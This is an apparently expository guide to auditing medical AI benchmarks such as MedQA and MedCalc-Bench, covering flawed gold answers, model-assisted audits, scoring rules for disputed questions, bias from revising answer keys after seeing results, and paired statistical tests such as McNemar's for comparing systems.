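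Song and Park also compared their results with MMLU-Redux, a version of MMLU that experts had checked for errors. Of the 373 questions in both sets, the experts had marked nine as flawed. The city test flagged two, both correctly. When Song and Park added a language model to judge whether questions and options were clear, the number of flags rose to 11, of which four were correct. Even the combined method missed five of the nine, so a benchmark that passes such a test may still have many flawed questions.

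### Language models as auditors

A language model can also judge the questions directly, but it has to be asked to do so. When Liu and colleagues gave the 26 flawed MedQA questions to o1 and o3-mini as ordinary exam questions, neither model pointed out a missing figure or an ambiguity in any of them. GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025, pointed out such a flaw in six.

Claude Opus 5.5 performed an explicit audit of this kind, which led to the removal of 125 questions. The audit covered 612 questions: the 107 that all twelve models missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve answered correctly. Claude saw the questions in mixed order, without seeing the models' answers or being told why each question was selected. It had to choose its own answer before rating the gold answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key,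 then reviewed every objection.

| Group | Questions | Wrong or outdated | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or otherwise flawed | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 65 |
| Leading models disagreed | 445 | 6 | 15 | 39 | 60 |
| All twelve models correct | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 25 of the 125 rejected gold answers were wrong or outdated. Most of the others were matters of interpretation, and clinicians may disagree about them too.

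Removing these questions barely changed the ranking, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. All twelve models had missed the same 65 of them, so only removing the other 60 could have changed the order. On GSM8K, by contrast, Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after other researchers revised the benchmark.

The 60 control questions show that Claude did not reject gold answers indiscriminately. But every model had already agreed with the key on these questions, so another model would probably agree too. They are weak evidence of how often Claude raises false alarms on hard questions, and no clinician has checked the 125. Claude may also share mistakes with the models it was auditing. On 94 questions, at least eight models had agreed on an answer other than the key's. The objection stood for 59 of these, and for 45 of the 59, the second reviewer's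 own answer matched the models'.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) used doctors to test the auditor when they repaired MedCalc-Bench, a benchmark that asks models to calculate medical scores from patient descriptions. Its gold answers are mostly numbers rather than options, and language models had helped to produce them: GPT-3.5 matched patients to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts did the arithmetic. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, the researchers audited the 1,047 test cases in three phases.

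They first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro each gold answer, a record of how the benchmark's creators had derived it, and access to web search. In 279 cases (26.6%), the model found a clinically meaningful error in at least four of five separate runs. In one case, the extraction step had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. In another, a script had counted part of a coma score twice. Some questions made no sense for the patient, such as one that asked for a high blood sugar correction for someone whose blood sugar was low.

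Ye and colleagues then had the same model calculate the answers without seeing the originals. In 286 cases (27.3%), the new answer differed from the original by more than the benchmark's 5% tolerance, or the model concluded that no answer was possible. The similar totals from the two phases are encouraging, but both phases used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the same misunderstanding could affect both.

In the last phase, three doctors calculated the answers to 50 cases, largely without seeing the original or new answers, which differed widely in most of the cases. The doctors' answers matched the new ones in 37 cases and the original ones in 10. The audit had clearly found real errors, but the model's replacement answer differed from the doctor's in 13 cases, about one in four. A language model can thus be good at finding faulty gold answers without being reliable enough to replace them. Only one doctor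 reviewed each case, so some of the remaining differences may be due to that doctor's judgement.

Errors in a benchmark can also spread to models trained on it. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on the original gold answers and one on the recalculated ones. The first scored 62.6% on the test set and the second 71.4%. The test was also graded with recalculated answers, which favoured the second copy, so the gap does not measure a gain in medical ability.

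Model judges are less reliable at spotting badly written questions. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had them check questions against 19 rules from educational research, such as having exactly one right answer and making the wrong options plausible. GPT-5's agreement with human judgments, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.50 on AI benchmarks and 0.30 on exams that educators had written for students, which are closer to medical exam questions.

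A repaired benchmark needs another audit, because Balepur and colleagues also found that repairs can introduce new flaws. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a language model wrote extra options that were meant to be wrong, but some are implausible and others are correct.

### Why the estimates differ

The audits report flaw rates from under 1% to over 25%. The table gives each result as a share of the whole benchmark or test set.

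| Audit | Questions examined | Questions flagged | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saab and colleagues, unanimous vote | all 1,273 in the MedQA test set | about 94 | 7.4% |
| Saab and colleagues, majority vote | the same 1,273 | up to about 266 | up to 20.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | the 63 in MedQA that o1 missed | 26 | 2.0% |
| Nananukul and Kejriwal, missed by all models | all 1,273 in the MedQA test set | 12 | 0.9% |
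| Nananukul and Kejriwal, audit by Claude | 612 of 3,076 in four benchmarks | 125 | 4.1% |
| Ye and colleagues, recalculation | all 1,047 in the MedCalc-Bench test set | 286 | 27.3% |

These figures measure different things. The doctors counted missing information, wrong gold answers and ambiguity. Liu and colleagues counted missing figures and later corrections, and the 12 questions that every model missed are only suspected of being faulty. The MedCalc-Bench figure is for a benchmark whose gold answers came largely from older language models, so it isn't evidence about exam questions that people wrote.

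The selection of questions has an even larger effect. Liu and colleagues checked only questions that o1 had missed, so they could not find flawed questions where o1 matched the key. The doctors found that 3.8% of questions, about 48, were missing information, but only 14 of o1's misses lacked a figure. If both teams would have judged the same questions incomplete, o1 matched the key on the other 34, about 70% of the 48. This fits the high agreement on flawed questions that Med-Gemini's scores implied.

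If a system's answers match the key on a share g of the flawed questions, reviewers who check only its misses can find at most the remaining share, 1 − g. For Med-Gemini, with g at about 82%, that would be 17 of the 94 flawed questions.

Checking only one system's misses also favours that system. If an evaluator removed only the 26 flawed questions that o1 missed, o1's score would rise from 95.1% to 97.0%. Another system that missed different flawed questions would still lose marks on them. An audit used to compare systems therefore has to cover every system's misses and some of the questions they all got right.

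The Claude audit included such questions, but only 60 of 1,448. It found no flaws in those 60, but the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, which would mean roughly 70 more flawed questions. The audit also skipped 1,076 questions on which the four leaders were all right or all wrong but the full set of twelve models had mixed results. Some of these may be questions that all four leaders missed and a weaker model got "right", which are among the most suspect. The 125 rejected gold answers are therefore an incomplete count and can't be used to estimate the full one.

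Estimates of MMLU's error rate have the same problem. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a rate of 6.49% for the whole benchmark. Of the questions that Song and Park's dataset shares with MMLU-Redux, nine (2.4%) are flawed. Neither figure is a good estimate for the six medical subjects, because error rates can differ between subjects.

### A workable audit order

An evaluator can begin with the cheap methods and save the doctors' time for the questions that need it. For a benchmark the size of MedQA, a reasonable order is:

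1. **Check the text.** Search all questions for duplicates, garbled options and references to absent figures. Nananukul and Kejriwal found ten pairs of MedBullets questions with the same text, four of which also had the same options.
2. **Use the answers already collected.** List the questions on which most strong systems choose the same non-gold option, those with a clearly negative correlation, and those on which the systems being compared differ. The last group matters most for a claimed gain, because only those questions can affect the difference between the scores.
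3. **Have a language model audit the list.** Mix in questions that are not on it, hide the systems' answers, and require the model to answer before it judges the key. Use a model from a different developer than the systems under test if possible, and have a second reviewer challenge each objection.
4. **Look up the source.** Compare the remaining suspects with the current version on the original platform, if there is one. This can settle cases of missing figures and corrected wording without a doctor.
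5. **Give the unsettled questions to at least three clinicians in the relevant specialty.** Have them answer first and see the key afterwards, as the MedQA raters did. Also give them a random sample of the questions that no earlier step flagged.

Evaluators can use the random sample to estimate how many flawed questions the earlier steps missed. Suppose those steps flag 150 of 1,273 questions and the clinicians confirm 60 as flawed. The clinicians also find six flawed questions in a random sample of 200 from the other 1,123. At that 3% rate, about 34 of the 1,123 are flawed, which brings the total to about 94, or 7.4% of the benchmark.

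Three ratings for each of these 350 questions would take about 74 hours at the pace of the MedQA raters, instead of 270, but the result would be less certain. Six out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 6%, so the share of flawed questions in the whole benchmark could be about 6% to 10%. A larger sample would narrow that range.

The evaluator should record the type of flaw and the votes for each question, since a wrong gold answer and a split among specialists may call for different scoring. The evaluator should finalize the list of flawed questions before anyone calculates how it changes the scores. Otherwise, someone could easily keep looking for flaws until their preferred system scores highest.

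## Decide how to score questions with a disputed answer

An audit produces a list of questions whose gold answers clinicians don't fully accept. Some of these answers are errors that the evaluator can correct using a guideline or the original source. On other questions, competent doctors choose different answers for good reasons, and further checking won't produce a single right one. The evaluator has to decide how to score both kinds.

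### Errors and real disagreements

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the doctors would still disagree if they all had the same information and made no mistakes. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. Annotation uncertainty comes from the people who label a case, who may be mistaken, inexperienced or confused by the instructions. Inherent uncertainty arises when the case doesn't contain enough information to settle the answer. More reviewers or better training can reduce only annotation uncertainty, usually at a high cost.

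When an answer is disputed because medical practice has changed, the answer key can usually be corrected. Until 2021, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised people at average risk to start screening for colorectal cancer at 50, and it now advises 45. If a benchmark is meant to test current American practice, an older question's gold answer of "50" is out of date.

Two answers can both be correct when regional guidelines differ. A patient whose blood pressure is consistently 134/84 has hypertension according to the main American guideline but not according to the main European one. A question about whether this patient has hypertension has a single correct answer if it names the guideline.

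Questions about the "most appropriate next step" are harder to repair. Two doctors can agree on the likely diagnosis, yet one orders a scan today and the other first repeats a blood test, because they accept different amounts of risk. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark on how urgently patients need care, a physician reviewed 20 of the most ambiguous cases, for which GPT-5.4 had chosen a level of urgency and described what made the case uncertain. The physician chose a different level in ten cases but still rated the description at least 4 out of 5 in all ten. In those cases, the physician and the model apparently differed on how much urgency the same uncertainty called for.

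### How often doctors disagree

The most direct evidence on exam questions comes from the relabelling of MedQA, where the doctors' initial choices overlapped by only about 50%. Some of their disagreement probably came from gaps in knowledge, since they agreed more after seeing the gold answer.

Saab and colleagues counted only 0.7% of questions as having more than one defensible answer, but this figure leaves out many disagreements because they included a question only if every rater kept at least two options. If one doctor was sure of A and another was sure of D, they did not count the question as flawed.

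Specialists also often disagree when they diagnose from images. In *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019), two dermatologists looking at the same case agreed on the most likely condition 58% of the time. Two panels of three agreed 71% of the time, so even a panel's verdict depended considerably on who was on it.

Experts can disagree even when they are choosing between only two diagnoses. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists in skin pathology had to tell a skin cancer from a common wart in 73 cases. They were unanimous in 43 cases and split three to three in five. In another four, most of them chose "wart" although the recorded diagnosis was cancer.

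Exam questions should cause less disagreement than these tasks, because exam writers design each case to point to one answer. The image studies therefore don't tell us how many exam questions are disputed, though they show that a disputed label may not mean anyone was careless.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that when the recorded answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random. If specialists are evenly divided between two answers, any one of them will match the recorded answer about half the time, as would someone flipping a coin, so a benchmark made up of such questions can't distinguish experts from people who guess.

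On the 20 *AcuityBench* cases, the physician matched the middle of an expert panel's ratings only six times. An evaluator who didn't know this would think a system with the same result was incompetent.

### One question under five rules

In the MedQA question about the 3-month-old girl with a heart murmur, both A (the gold answer) and D are defensible unless the case includes the sentence about muscle spasms that the original platform later added.

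Suppose ten heart specialists answer the version without that sentence. Six choose A and four choose D. System X answers A and system Y answers D. Each system has matched the key on 1,204 of the other 1,272 questions.

| Rule | Marks for X | Marks for Y | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 1 | 0 | 94.66% | 94.58% |
| Correct the question and ask again | 1 | 1, if Y now answers A | 94.66% | 94.66% |
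| Drop the question | – | – | 94.65% | 94.65% |
| Accept both answers | 1 | 1 | 94.66% | 94.66% |
| Score by the share of experts | 0.6 | 0.4 | 94.63% | 94.61% |

A single question hardly affects the scores. But if there were 40 like it, and X gave the gold answer to all of them while Y gave the alternative, X would lead by 3.1 points under the original key, by 0.6 points if marks followed the experts' votes, and not at all under the other three rules.

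Keeping the original answer key allows comparison with older scores, which is a good reason to always report the score it produces. But it also rewards a system for picking whichever of two defensible answers the exam writers preferred.

Correction is the best choice when a source settles the matter. The evaluator can rescore the existing answers if only the recorded letter changes, but every system has to answer again if the wording changes, as it did here. A corrected key can be much more accurate and still contain mistakes. When Ye and colleagues had a language model recalculate the answers to a clinical benchmark, the average percentage error against doctors' own calculations fell from 72.7% to 20.1%.

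An evaluator can drop a question without anyone knowing the right answer, so dropping is suitable when a question's figure is missing and nobody can find it. But if the evaluator drops every question that doctors argue about, the remaining test contains fewer of the difficult judgements that doctors face in practice.

Accepting several answers keeps disputed questions in the test. It suits questions where the reviewers agree that more than one option is defensible and safe. But it makes guessing easier, since a blind guess among four options succeeds half the time when two count as correct.

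Scoring by the share of experts who chose each answer preserves the most information, but it needs more opinions than most benchmarks have. It also makes a score of 100% impossible, because the best single answer to the heart question earns 0.6. The evaluator should report the highest possible total next to the score. A popular answer may also be dangerous, so the reviewers should be able to give an option no credit even if some experts chose it.

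### Scoring against uncertain expert opinion

With a majority vote, six votes out of ten produce the same gold answer as ten out of ten. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) criticises this practice because it favours models that match the majority label over models that predict a realistic degree of uncertainty. The paper supports comparing probabilities directly instead. For the heart question, a system could then answer "60% A, 40% D" and earn full credit for reproducing the experts' views.

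*The problem with the ‘truth’* makes a similar proposal for endometriosis, a disease in which scans, surgery and tissue samples often give conflicting results. If three radiologists interpret an ultrasound sign differently, the label could record all three opinions instead of a single consensus.

Three opinions are a very small sample, though, and even ten may not show what most specialists think. If the evaluator starts with no preference between A and D, a 6–4 vote for A implies a probability of about 73% that most specialists would choose A. A 60–40 vote among a hundred specialists would raise this to about 98%. The larger panel makes the majority's choice clearer, but the case is just as ambiguous, because 40% of those asked preferred D in both votes.

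Stutz and colleagues built their scoring method around this distinction. They treat the experts' opinions as evidence about an unknown distribution of plausible answers, and then proceed as follows:

1. Use a statistical model to generate many distributions that are compatible with the opinions.
2. Find the top-ranked answer in each distribution.
3. Give a system's answer credit equal to the share of distributions in which it ranks first.
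4. Average the credits over all questions to obtain the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

For the heart question, X would earn about 0.73 instead of 0.6, and Y about 0.27 instead of 0.4. If the experts' opinions left no doubt about the leading answer, this score would equal ordinary accuracy.

Stutz and colleagues tested the method on a dermatology dataset in which systems use three photographs to choose among 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists had ranked the possible conditions for each case by likelihood. Earlier work had combined their rankings by giving a first choice one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point. The condition with the most points became the correct answer.

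In one case, six dermatologists produced these lists:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma | haemangioma | melanoma |
| 2 | angiokeratoma | atypical naevus | – |
| 3 | haemangioma | melanocytic naevus, melanoma or bruising | – |
| 4 | haemangioma, melanoma or skin tag | – | – |
| 5 | melanoma | – | – |
| 6 | haemangioma | melanoma | melanocytic naevus |

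If tied conditions share the points for their place, haemangioma (a harmless growth of blood vessels) gets about 2.8 points and melanoma (a dangerous cancer) gets 2.3. Haemangioma would then become the correct answer, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma.

The researchers then compared two models that each named three possible conditions. Both included haemangioma, so both would pass an ordinary test of whether the correct answer is among the three. Only model B also included melanoma. With one statistical model for combining the lists, A scored 0.70 and B scored 1. With another, A scored 0.52 and B scored 0.99. The adjusted score reflects a difference that could matter a great deal to the patient but doesn't show up when answers are scored against a single correct one.

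This case was unusually difficult, but in at least a quarter of the dataset, the opinions left substantial doubt about which condition ranked first. Across the whole test, a model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which of the compatible distributions the researchers used. When they required models to name all the leading conditions, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the models changed.

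Two dermatologists reviewed some of the most disputed cases and attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a few cases to labellers' mistakes. Their discussion was informal, but it suggests that a larger or more careful panel would not have settled most of these cases.

The uncertainty also affects methods that use labels to set a margin of safety. In a companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023), researchers calibrated lists of possible diagnoses to include the right one 72% of the time. Lists calibrated with voted labels fell short of that target by 10% on average when judged against the experts' opinions.

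The method of Stutz and colleagues assumes that experts form their opinions independently, so a misconception they share will look like certainty. The evaluator must also choose how far to trust the experts. More trust narrows the range of compatible distributions and generally raises the score. Because nobody knows the right level of trust, the researchers show how much the results change across a range of levels.

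Time is a further obstacle, since ten ratings for each of 100 disputed questions would take about 71 hours at the pace of the MedQA raters. With only three opinions per question, comparing the model with a doctor may be more informative. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one dermatologist at a time and scores both that person and the models against the rest. If the dermatologist agrees with the others 60% of the time, 62% is a good result for a model.

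### Revising the key after seeing the results

Any of the five rules can be fair if the evaluator chooses it before learning which system missed which question, but it becomes unreliable if chosen afterward. OpenEvidence, which provides an AI search engine for clinicians, published a result in September 2026 that shows this problem.

OpenEvidence released its model Darwin on 3 September. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI* reports the company's claim that Darwin is the first AI model to get a perfect score on MedQA. The score covers a reduced set of 660 questions. OpenEvidence's own physicians had reviewed every question that any of the evaluated models missed.

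TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the results on this set, from which the number of misses follows:

| Model | Score | Questions missed out of 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.7% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1% | 6 |

There is a good case for filtering out MedQA's flawed questions. With them included, a score of 100% would suggest memorisation rather than better medical ability. OpenEvidence's physicians also reviewed the other models' answers that were marked wrong, which is fairer than reviewing only Darwin's. The company said it was publishing Darwin's explanation for every answer, so outside doctors can check its reasoning (van Weelie, 2026, *OpenEvidence launches four medical AI models*).

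However, the review of missed questions cannot easily explain why the set is so small. If the company started with the standard test set, it removed 613 questions. Suppose each of the four models missed 68 questions, like the leaders in the September comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal, and no two missed the same question. The physicians would then have reviewed 272 questions. Even if they rejected them all, other filters would have had to remove at least 341 more.

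A filter can change a test's difficulty even when it is meant to do something else. The dermatology comparison that left out one doctor at a time started with 318 cases that all three dermatologists had considered clear enough to grade. The researchers could reconstruct each doctor's separate list of diagnoses for only 78 of them. Those 78 cases were more ambiguous than the other 240. They had more possible diagnoses, and the doctors were less confident. OpenEvidence's filters may have made its test harder or easier, and only the models' scores on the removed questions would show which.

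The review itself can raise scores even when the reviewers are impartial. On the questions Med-Gemini had missed, about a quarter of the time a single doctor rejected a gold answer that at least one other doctor accepted. Suppose a test has 1,200 questions, all of them sound. System A misses 40 and system B misses 60, including 20 that both miss. If reviewers wrongly reject a quarter of the 80 missed questions at random and remove them from the test, A's score rises from 96.7% to about 97.5% and B's from 95.0% to about 96.2%, even though neither system has improved.

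Reviewers who favour A can distort the comparison more. If they find a reason to drop all 40 questions that A missed, A scores 100% and B scores 96.6%, so A's lead doubles. Even honest reviewers may favour A, because reading a well-argued explanation for A's answer can make the gold answer seem less convincing.

The three rival models still have errors on the final set, so OpenEvidence's physicians did not reject every question that a model had missed. Darwin, however, has no errors on that set. This could happen if Darwin had missed only flawed questions and a perfect review removed them all, or if it had made some real errors but the reviewers excused them or another filter removed those questions.

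Knowing how many questions Darwin originally missed would help to distinguish these explanations. If each miss independently had a 10% chance of being a real error, and the reviewers judged every miss correctly, the chance of a perfect revised score would be 12% with 20 misses and 1.5% with 40. The more questions the model missed at first, the more surprising a perfect revised score is, unless the reviewers had good evidence against nearly all of those gold answers.

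Darwin matched the answer key on all 660 questions that remained, and three other models each matched it on at least 654. This result does not give Darwin's score on the standard MedQA test or show that its medical knowledge is perfect. Darwin scored 72.8% on MedXpertQA, a harder benchmark, so it still misses many medical exam questions. Most outsiders can't run the full MedQA test on Darwin themselves because the company grants access only by application.

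### Rules that prevent bias

The evaluator should write down the scoring rules before running the systems, or at least before anyone compares the systems' answers with the key. The rules should specify how many clinicians must reject a gold answer, which flaws lead to correction and which to removal, what happens if the clinicians still disagree, and when the review ends. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023) used a set criterion to decide when to stop searching for faulty images, and several dermatologists confirmed the problems.

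The reviewers should not see the systems' answers or explanations, or know which questions a system missed. Preferably, they should not work for the developer of a system being tested. If the developer pays for the review, an outside person can mix the questions and hold back the results until the reviewers have recorded their votes.

The questions chosen for review must include some that every system was marked correct on, so that reviewers can also find marks earned by matching a wrong gold answer.

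Suppose a system missed 68 of 1,273 questions, and at least one system missed each of 150 questions. Reviewers reject 45 of the 150, including 30 that this system missed. Dropping those 45 raises the system's score from 94.7% to 96.9%. The reviewers also check 150 of the 1,123 questions that every system matched, and find wrong gold answers in three. At that rate, about 22 of the 1,123 have a wrong gold answer. If the evaluator found and corrected them all, the system would lose 22 marks and its score would fall to 95.1%, so most of the apparent improvement came from reviewing only the missed questions.

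The evaluator should report both the original and revised scores, with the number of questions each is based on. The published results should list every changed or removed question, with the reason, the reviewers' votes and each system's answer. If one system leads only after the revision, outside clinicians can examine the questions that put it ahead.

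## Test whether a difference between two systems is real

Two equally good systems rarely get the same score, even when the answer key has no errors. The selection of questions affects each score, and a model may answer the same question differently in two runs. An evaluator has to know how large a difference chance alone could produce before treating a gain as real.

### The margin around one score

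Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger imaginary collection. The score on the benchmark is then an estimate of the score on the whole collection. For a score s on N questions, the standard error, which measures how much the estimate typically varies between draws, is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / N).

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score. For a score of 95% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions, that is ±1.2 points, or about 15 questions.

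The top three models on the Vals AI list score 96.52%, 96.38% and 96.37%. The gap between first and third would be about two questions on MedQA's test set, or three on Vals AI's own sample of 2,000. Each score on 2,000 questions has a confidence interval of about ±0.8 points, so the scores are too close to rank the three models.

Scores based on 2,000 single answers would be multiples of 0.05%, but none of these three scores is, so Vals AI must have averaged over several versions or runs of each question. The extra answers add little precision, because a system that misses a question will usually miss close variants of it. Miller recommends grouping related questions when calculating the standard error. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, grouping the translations raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

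If only the two scores are available, the standard error of their difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Two systems near 95% on MedQA would have to differ by 1.7 points, or about 22 questions, for the difference to be statistically significant. Checking whether their confidence intervals overlap is a stricter test, because the intervals stop overlapping only at a difference of 2.4 points, so two systems can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

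*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) uses the same formula to measure saturation. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap, and finds saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. On its index, which runs from 0 to 1, the Vals AI list scores 0.99, which the paper would label "very high". But by default the index uses the square root of the number of questions, so 2,000 questions count as about 45. With the full 2,000, the index falls to 0.59, or "moderate". The gap between first and fifth place is within the margin of error either way.

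### Compare the systems question by question

The formula for two separate scores discards information when both systems answered the same questions. If the test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores fall, but the difference between them changes much less. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the discordant questions, which one system gets right and the other gets wrong.

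Suppose two systems answer the same N questions. System A alone is right on b of them and system B alone is right on c, so their scores differ by (b − c)/N. If the systems are equally good, each of those b + c questions is equally likely to favor either system, like a fair coin toss. McNemar's test gives the probability, called the p-value, that b + c fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as b to c. By convention, the difference is statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

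Basdemirci and Tassoker (2026), in *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, tested three models on 233 questions from Turkey's exam for specialist training. GPT-5.1 got 228 right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 225 and Gemini Pro 3 got 224. GPT-5.1 led Gemini by 1.7 points, but only six questions were answered correctly by one of these two models and not the other. GPT-5.1 got five of them right and Gemini got one. Six coin tosses split at least that unevenly 22% of the time, so the lead is not statistically significant. It would have been significant if GPT-5.1 had got all six right and Gemini none.

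The lead a system needs grows with the number of discordant questions. For MedQA's test set, the exact version of the test gives these thresholds:

| Discordant questions | Share of test set | Closest significant split | Net lead | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5% | 6 to 0 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 1.6% | 15 to 5 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 38 | 3.0% | 26 to 12 | 14 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 6.3% | 50 to 30 | 20 | 1.6 |
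| 150 | 11.8% | 88 to 62 | 26 | 2.0 |

With 38 discordant questions, a split of 25 to 13 isn't significant (p = 0.07), but a split of 26 to 12 is (p ≈ 0.03). Even with the 26-to-12 split, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about 0.2 to 2.0 points, so the result suggests that one system is better but doesn't show by how much.

Developers seldom publish answers to individual questions. When those answers are unavailable, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. By this rule, if two systems score near 95% on MedQA, the lead would have to exceed about 1.2 points to count as real. The rule comes from benchmarks in other fields, such as programming and mathematics, and two versions of one model may differ on fewer questions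 than the rule implies.

The same test applies to a perfect score. On OpenEvidence's reduced set of 660 questions, Darwin missed none and its closest rival missed two. If the two models were equally accurate, both misses would fall on the same model half the time, so these results do not show a real difference between them. The interval formula also fails at 100%, where it gives a margin of zero. A better method shows that a perfect score on 660 questions is compatible with a true error rate of about one in 200.

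Passing the test once also differs from being likely to pass it. A system whose true lead is exactly at the threshold will fall short about half the time. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true lead δ in 80% of attempts:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ².

V is the variance of the difference on a single question, which is close to the share of discordant questions. If that share is 3%, MedQA can detect a true lead of about 1.4 points. Detecting a lead of half a point would take about 9,400 questions, more than seven times the size of its test set. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this calculation and the paired comparison.

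To judge a claimed gain, an evaluator can proceed as follows:

1. Choose the prompts and settings on separate questions, and calculate the smallest lead the test set can detect.
2. Run both systems on the same test questions, with the same rules for extracting answers.
3. Count the discordant questions in each direction and apply the exact McNemar's test.
4. Report the lead with its interval, as well as the p-value.
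5. Check how many of the discordant questions are flawed.

### Which questions separate the systems

Most questions contribute nothing to a comparison between two strong systems. In the September 2026 comparison, Nananukul and Kejriwal counted how many questions all twelve models in their main analysis got right or wrong:

| Benchmark | Questions | All twelve right | All twelve wrong | Mixed results |
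|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 668 (52%) | 12 (0.9%) | 593 (47%) |
| MedMCQA | 1,000 | 395 (40%) | 48 (4.8%) | 557 (56%) |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 286 (57%) | 42 (8.4%) | 172 (34%) |
| MedBullets | 303 | 99 (33%) | 5 (1.7%) | 199 (66%) |
| Total | 3,076 | 1,448 (47%) | 107 (3.5%) | 1,521 (49%) |

Even the last column overstates how many questions can distinguish the leading models, because many of those questions only separate weak models from strong ones. Some of the four leading models were right and others wrong on only 445 questions, or 14%.

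Reporting scores only on the harder questions makes a difference look larger without making it more certain. A lead of 14 questions is 1.1 points on the full MedQA test set but 2.4 points on the 593 questions with mixed results. The p-value is the same in both cases because the discordant questions are the same.

Item response theory, a branch of test theory, measures how well each question separates systems. The Rasch model, which Truong and colleagues used to look for flawed questions, gives each question only a difficulty. A common extension adds a discrimination dⱼ, which says how steeply the chance of success rises with ability:

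P(system i answers question j correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−dⱼ(θᵢ − zⱼ))).

The information that a question provides about a system's ability is dⱼ²P(1 − P), where dⱼ is the question's discrimination and P is the system's chance of answering correctly. For a given discrimination, the information is greatest when P is 50%, and about five times as great as when P is 95%. A test for today's leading systems therefore needs sound questions that they get right about half the time.

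Reliably estimating two quantities for every question takes results from many systems, and a dozen is too few. Wang adds that when models often change their answers between runs, a single question's results are mostly noise. An evaluator can use the estimates to choose questions for a new test, but shouldn't drop a question from an existing one just because its estimated discrimination is low.

### How much an added method can gain

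Developers often try to improve a model by adding a method such as retrieval, which finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. Before testing such a method, an evaluator can work out its error budget, the number of errors it could repair.

In the test by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 missed 63 of MedQA's 1,273 questions, and 26 of those questions were flawed. That leaves at most 37 real errors, or 2.9 percentage points. If a method corrected half of them without introducing new ones, the score would rise by about 1.5 points, from 95.1% to 96.5%. Counting all 63 misses as errors would make this 50% reduction in fixable errors look like a 29% reduction.

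New errors can quickly cancel the gain. Suppose the method repairs 18 errors but introduces errors in 12 (1%) of the 1,210 answers that matched the key. The net gain is six questions, or 0.5 percentage points, which is not significant (p = 0.36). With the same 12 new errors, the method would have to repair 25 of the 37 errors (68%) for a significant gain.

A method that corrects 18 wrong answers and introduces 12 new errors has the same net gain as one that corrects six and introduces none. For a medical system the two are quite different, so the evaluator should report corrections and new errors separately and have clinicians review both.

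### Variation between runs

A model that generates text by random sampling may give different answers to the same question. Wang calls this variation "prediction noise" and calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". Running a system five times and reporting the spread of its scores measures only prediction noise. A model that always repeated its answers would get the same score every time, but that score would still depend on which questions the benchmark included.

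A simple check is to compare a system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples of one model's answers, which have no true difference between them. If two runs of the same system disagree on 25 MedQA questions, random variation may also explain many of the 38 disagreements between that system and a rival.

Averaging several runs reduces prediction noise. In an example by Miller where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, two runs cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that a paired comparison can detect differences of about 8 points with single runs and 2 to 4 points with averaging. The benefit on MedQA depends on how often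 the systems change their answers between runs.

The evaluator should average each system's marks on each question across runs, then calculate the standard error from the differences between the two systems' averages, because repeating 1,273 questions five times does not produce 6,365 independent questions. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, to zero is no substitute for averaging repeated runs. In another of Miller's examples, doing so turned even chances of success into consistent hits and misses, and tripled the part of the variance that averaging cannot remove.

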